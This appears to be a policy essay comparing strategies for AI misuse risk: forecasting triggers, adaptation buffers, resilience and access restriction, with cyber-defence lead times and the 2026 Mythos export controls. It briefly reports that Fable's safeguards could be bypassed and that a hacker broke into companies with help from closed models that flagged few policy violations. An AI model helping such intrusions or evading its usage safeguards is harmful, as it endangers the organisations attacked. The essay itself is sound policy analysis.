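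Extending a trend can give earlier notice than waiting for a result. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes an early 2025 forecast that scores on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent in a year. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026, so the forecast was slightly too high, but someone who had used it to start preparing would have gained most of a year.

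These approaches work better together. A rule can take effect on a fixed date unless a test result brings it forward. Governments can also draft and pass the rule early. Suppose that takes two of the three years, and complying with the rule takes one. If governments do the drafting and passing now and leave the rule dormant, the trigger only has to give one year's warning. A trigger of about $600,000 would do that with 90 per cent confidence. The cost should take about two and a half years to reach that level, and nobody would have to comply before then.

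### What to do with the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it, because they cannot stop the spread indefinitely. She calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available.

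Toner accepts that governments can monitor frontier AI, because it depends on a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop terrorists from getting AI help with a weapon, governments would have to control access to a fixed level of AI capability, even as it got cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

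Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of dangerous capabilities, and she supports keeping frontier models private for a while. Researchers can also spot the danger earlier, for example by running trials of how much AI helps novices. Governments could then educate infrastructure operators, improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrived together, along with economic or political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to this with GLM-5.3, which improved through post-training alone.

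Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation measures into *avoidance* of misuse, *defence* against an attempt and *remedy* for the damage. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, avoidance includes international agreements to prosecute attackers, defence includes sharing information about threats, and remedy includes backup equipment and plans for rapid repairs.

Planners can use these categories to set a deadline for each measure. Avoidance measures have to be in place before anyone tries to misuse the capability, whereas a repair plan is useful whenever an attack comes. Bernardi and colleagues compare this work to adapting to climate change, which happens alongside efforts to cut emissions. Some adaptation happens spontaneously, but it usually benefits from planning. For example, pedestrians became more careful as traffic grew, but speed limits and road safety campaigns also reduced deaths.

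### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner in opposing restrictions. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should invest in *resilience*, the ability to withstand and adapt to harm, before turning to "extraordinary" controls. They consider a control more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

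A ban on releasing AI models could have all three features. It would burden developers and legitimate users because of what a few criminals might do. To make it work, governments might need to license models and restrict what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow as models improve, and they want the ban's supporters to say where they would stop.

They draw on the history of software security. Tools that search programs for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone, including criminals, could download the tools, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. The US government also tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s but later gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

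Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes were not painless. Fifteen-year-olds once took down major websites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, legislators and private organisations to work together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. They worry about relying on that order because a single technical breakthrough could make dangerous models cheap before anyone had prepared.

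### The case for restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. It proposes tracking AI chips much as governments track enriched uranium, protecting model weights from theft, and requiring safeguards on models that the public can use. It also suggests an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

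They think a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would limit one that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, and they put AI for biological weapons in that group. An engineered pathogen copies itself, so it can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and "many viruses still do not have a cure." Defences can also fail after decades of effort. The United States spent heavily on intercepting nuclear missiles during the Cold War and never found a reliable way to do it.

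Like Barnett, *Bare Minimum Mitigations* stresses that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, whereas a government can lift an unnecessary restriction later. It supports caution about releasing models that could rapidly improve themselves to a catastrophic level, until society has shown that it can withstand the attacks they would make possible. It is unsure whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, so it places the burden of proof on those who want to release such a model.

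Hendrycks and colleagues write that restricting access is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to build resilience, though Toner reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely. They also recommend stockpiling protective equipment, as she does. They therefore disagree with her less than her reading suggests, mostly about how much effort to put into each approach and whether to forbid some open-weight releases.

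Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all support synthesis screening as a way to make society more resilient, even though it also restricts access to DNA. They may accept this restriction more easily because it applies to an ingredient of the weapon instead of a general-purpose technology.

### Can defences be ready in time?

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' head start might have been enough for companies that used Claude Mythos Preview to fix important software. Biological defences take much longer because governments have to develop vaccines, build infrastructure and stockpile equipment. The paper describes perfect resilience to pathogens as "nearly impossible".

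A few weeks was too optimistic even for much software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), counts GLM-5.3 as the arrival of models comparable to Mythos Preview. On that view, defenders had less than five months. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* concludes that the new models sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair, which fits the early backlog from Project Glasswing.

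A fix does not protect users until they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in six recent versions of Firefox after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users had the update. Planners therefore need to count the lead time until users install the fix, rather than until someone writes it.

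Hospitals, water companies and ports will take longer still. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that they often lack security staff and run old systems that they cannot easily interrupt. Access to a powerful model does little for them unless somebody turns it into a tool they can use and helps them install it. One American programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems. Ee and Kraprayoon want a much larger, government-backed effort, modelled on the US programme that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines.

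They also warn that restricting AI models could leave defenders unprepared if nobody uses the time gained, and they compare this to China's experience in the pandemic. China kept the virus out of most people's lives for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones and many elderly people did not take them. When China lifted its restrictions, a wave of deaths followed.

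### Does restriction buy months or years?

Recent estimates of the lag are mostly in months. Ee and Kraprayoon put it at about eight months for open-weight models, slightly longer than the cyber estimates from AISI and Barry. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from having models comparable to the new American ones, if it does not have them already.

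In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He describes an unsophisticated hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models. The models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies in more than 1,000 sessions. This is evidence against relying on safeguards, although a more closely monitored service might have caught the hacker.

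Restrictions could achieve a longer delay than these figures show. The figures come from a period when Chinese developers were free to publish powerful models, and no agreement like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose has been tried. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on dangerous weapons because all three feared losing control of them. But an agreement on AI would need China's support, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

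Even a short delay can matter if a defence is nearly ready. In the invented example, a defence that takes four years has a 43 per cent chance of coming after the crossing. If a restriction delays the crossing by six months, that chance falls to 25 per cent. For a defence that takes eight years, the same delay lowers the chance only from 98 per cent to 97. Restriction is therefore most useful for giving people time to finish work already under way. That is a problem for biology, where advocates think restriction is most necessary but some defences take longest to build.

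Delay has some value even if no defence is ready when it ends. If a capability would lead to one catastrophic attack every twenty years on average, keeping it out of reach for another six months avoids about a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack. If such an attack could kill millions, avoiding that risk may justify considerable sacrifices.

### What controls cost

In June 2026 the United States suddenly restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon warned the White House on 12 June that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls on both models that applied to all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew the models from everyone. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

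Both defenders and attackers lost access for about two weeks. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues against this approach in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, because turning models into reliable defences takes a lot of experimentation. He wants students, hobbyists and ordinary security engineers to have access, not just a few large companies. Ee and Kraprayoon defend managed access but acknowledge that it can also make a developer's claims hard to check.

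Some controls restrict liberty more than others. Having developers test a model before release is a modest burden, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it could help defenders if done well. Keeping dangerous models off every home computer would require far more surveillance, and the burden would grow as the necessary hardware got cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves reject some strict measures. They oppose trying to secure AI companies against the most capable governments, partly because doing so could force out many foreign researchers.

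Leicht and Phillips-Robins think emergencies make harsh controls more likely. If officials have no tested way to assess a dangerous open-weight model, security agencies can easily persuade them that a ban is the only choice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want CAISI to develop tests for such models now, taking into account that users will probably remove the safeguards. Officials would then have the evidence to permit a safe release or stop a dangerous one.
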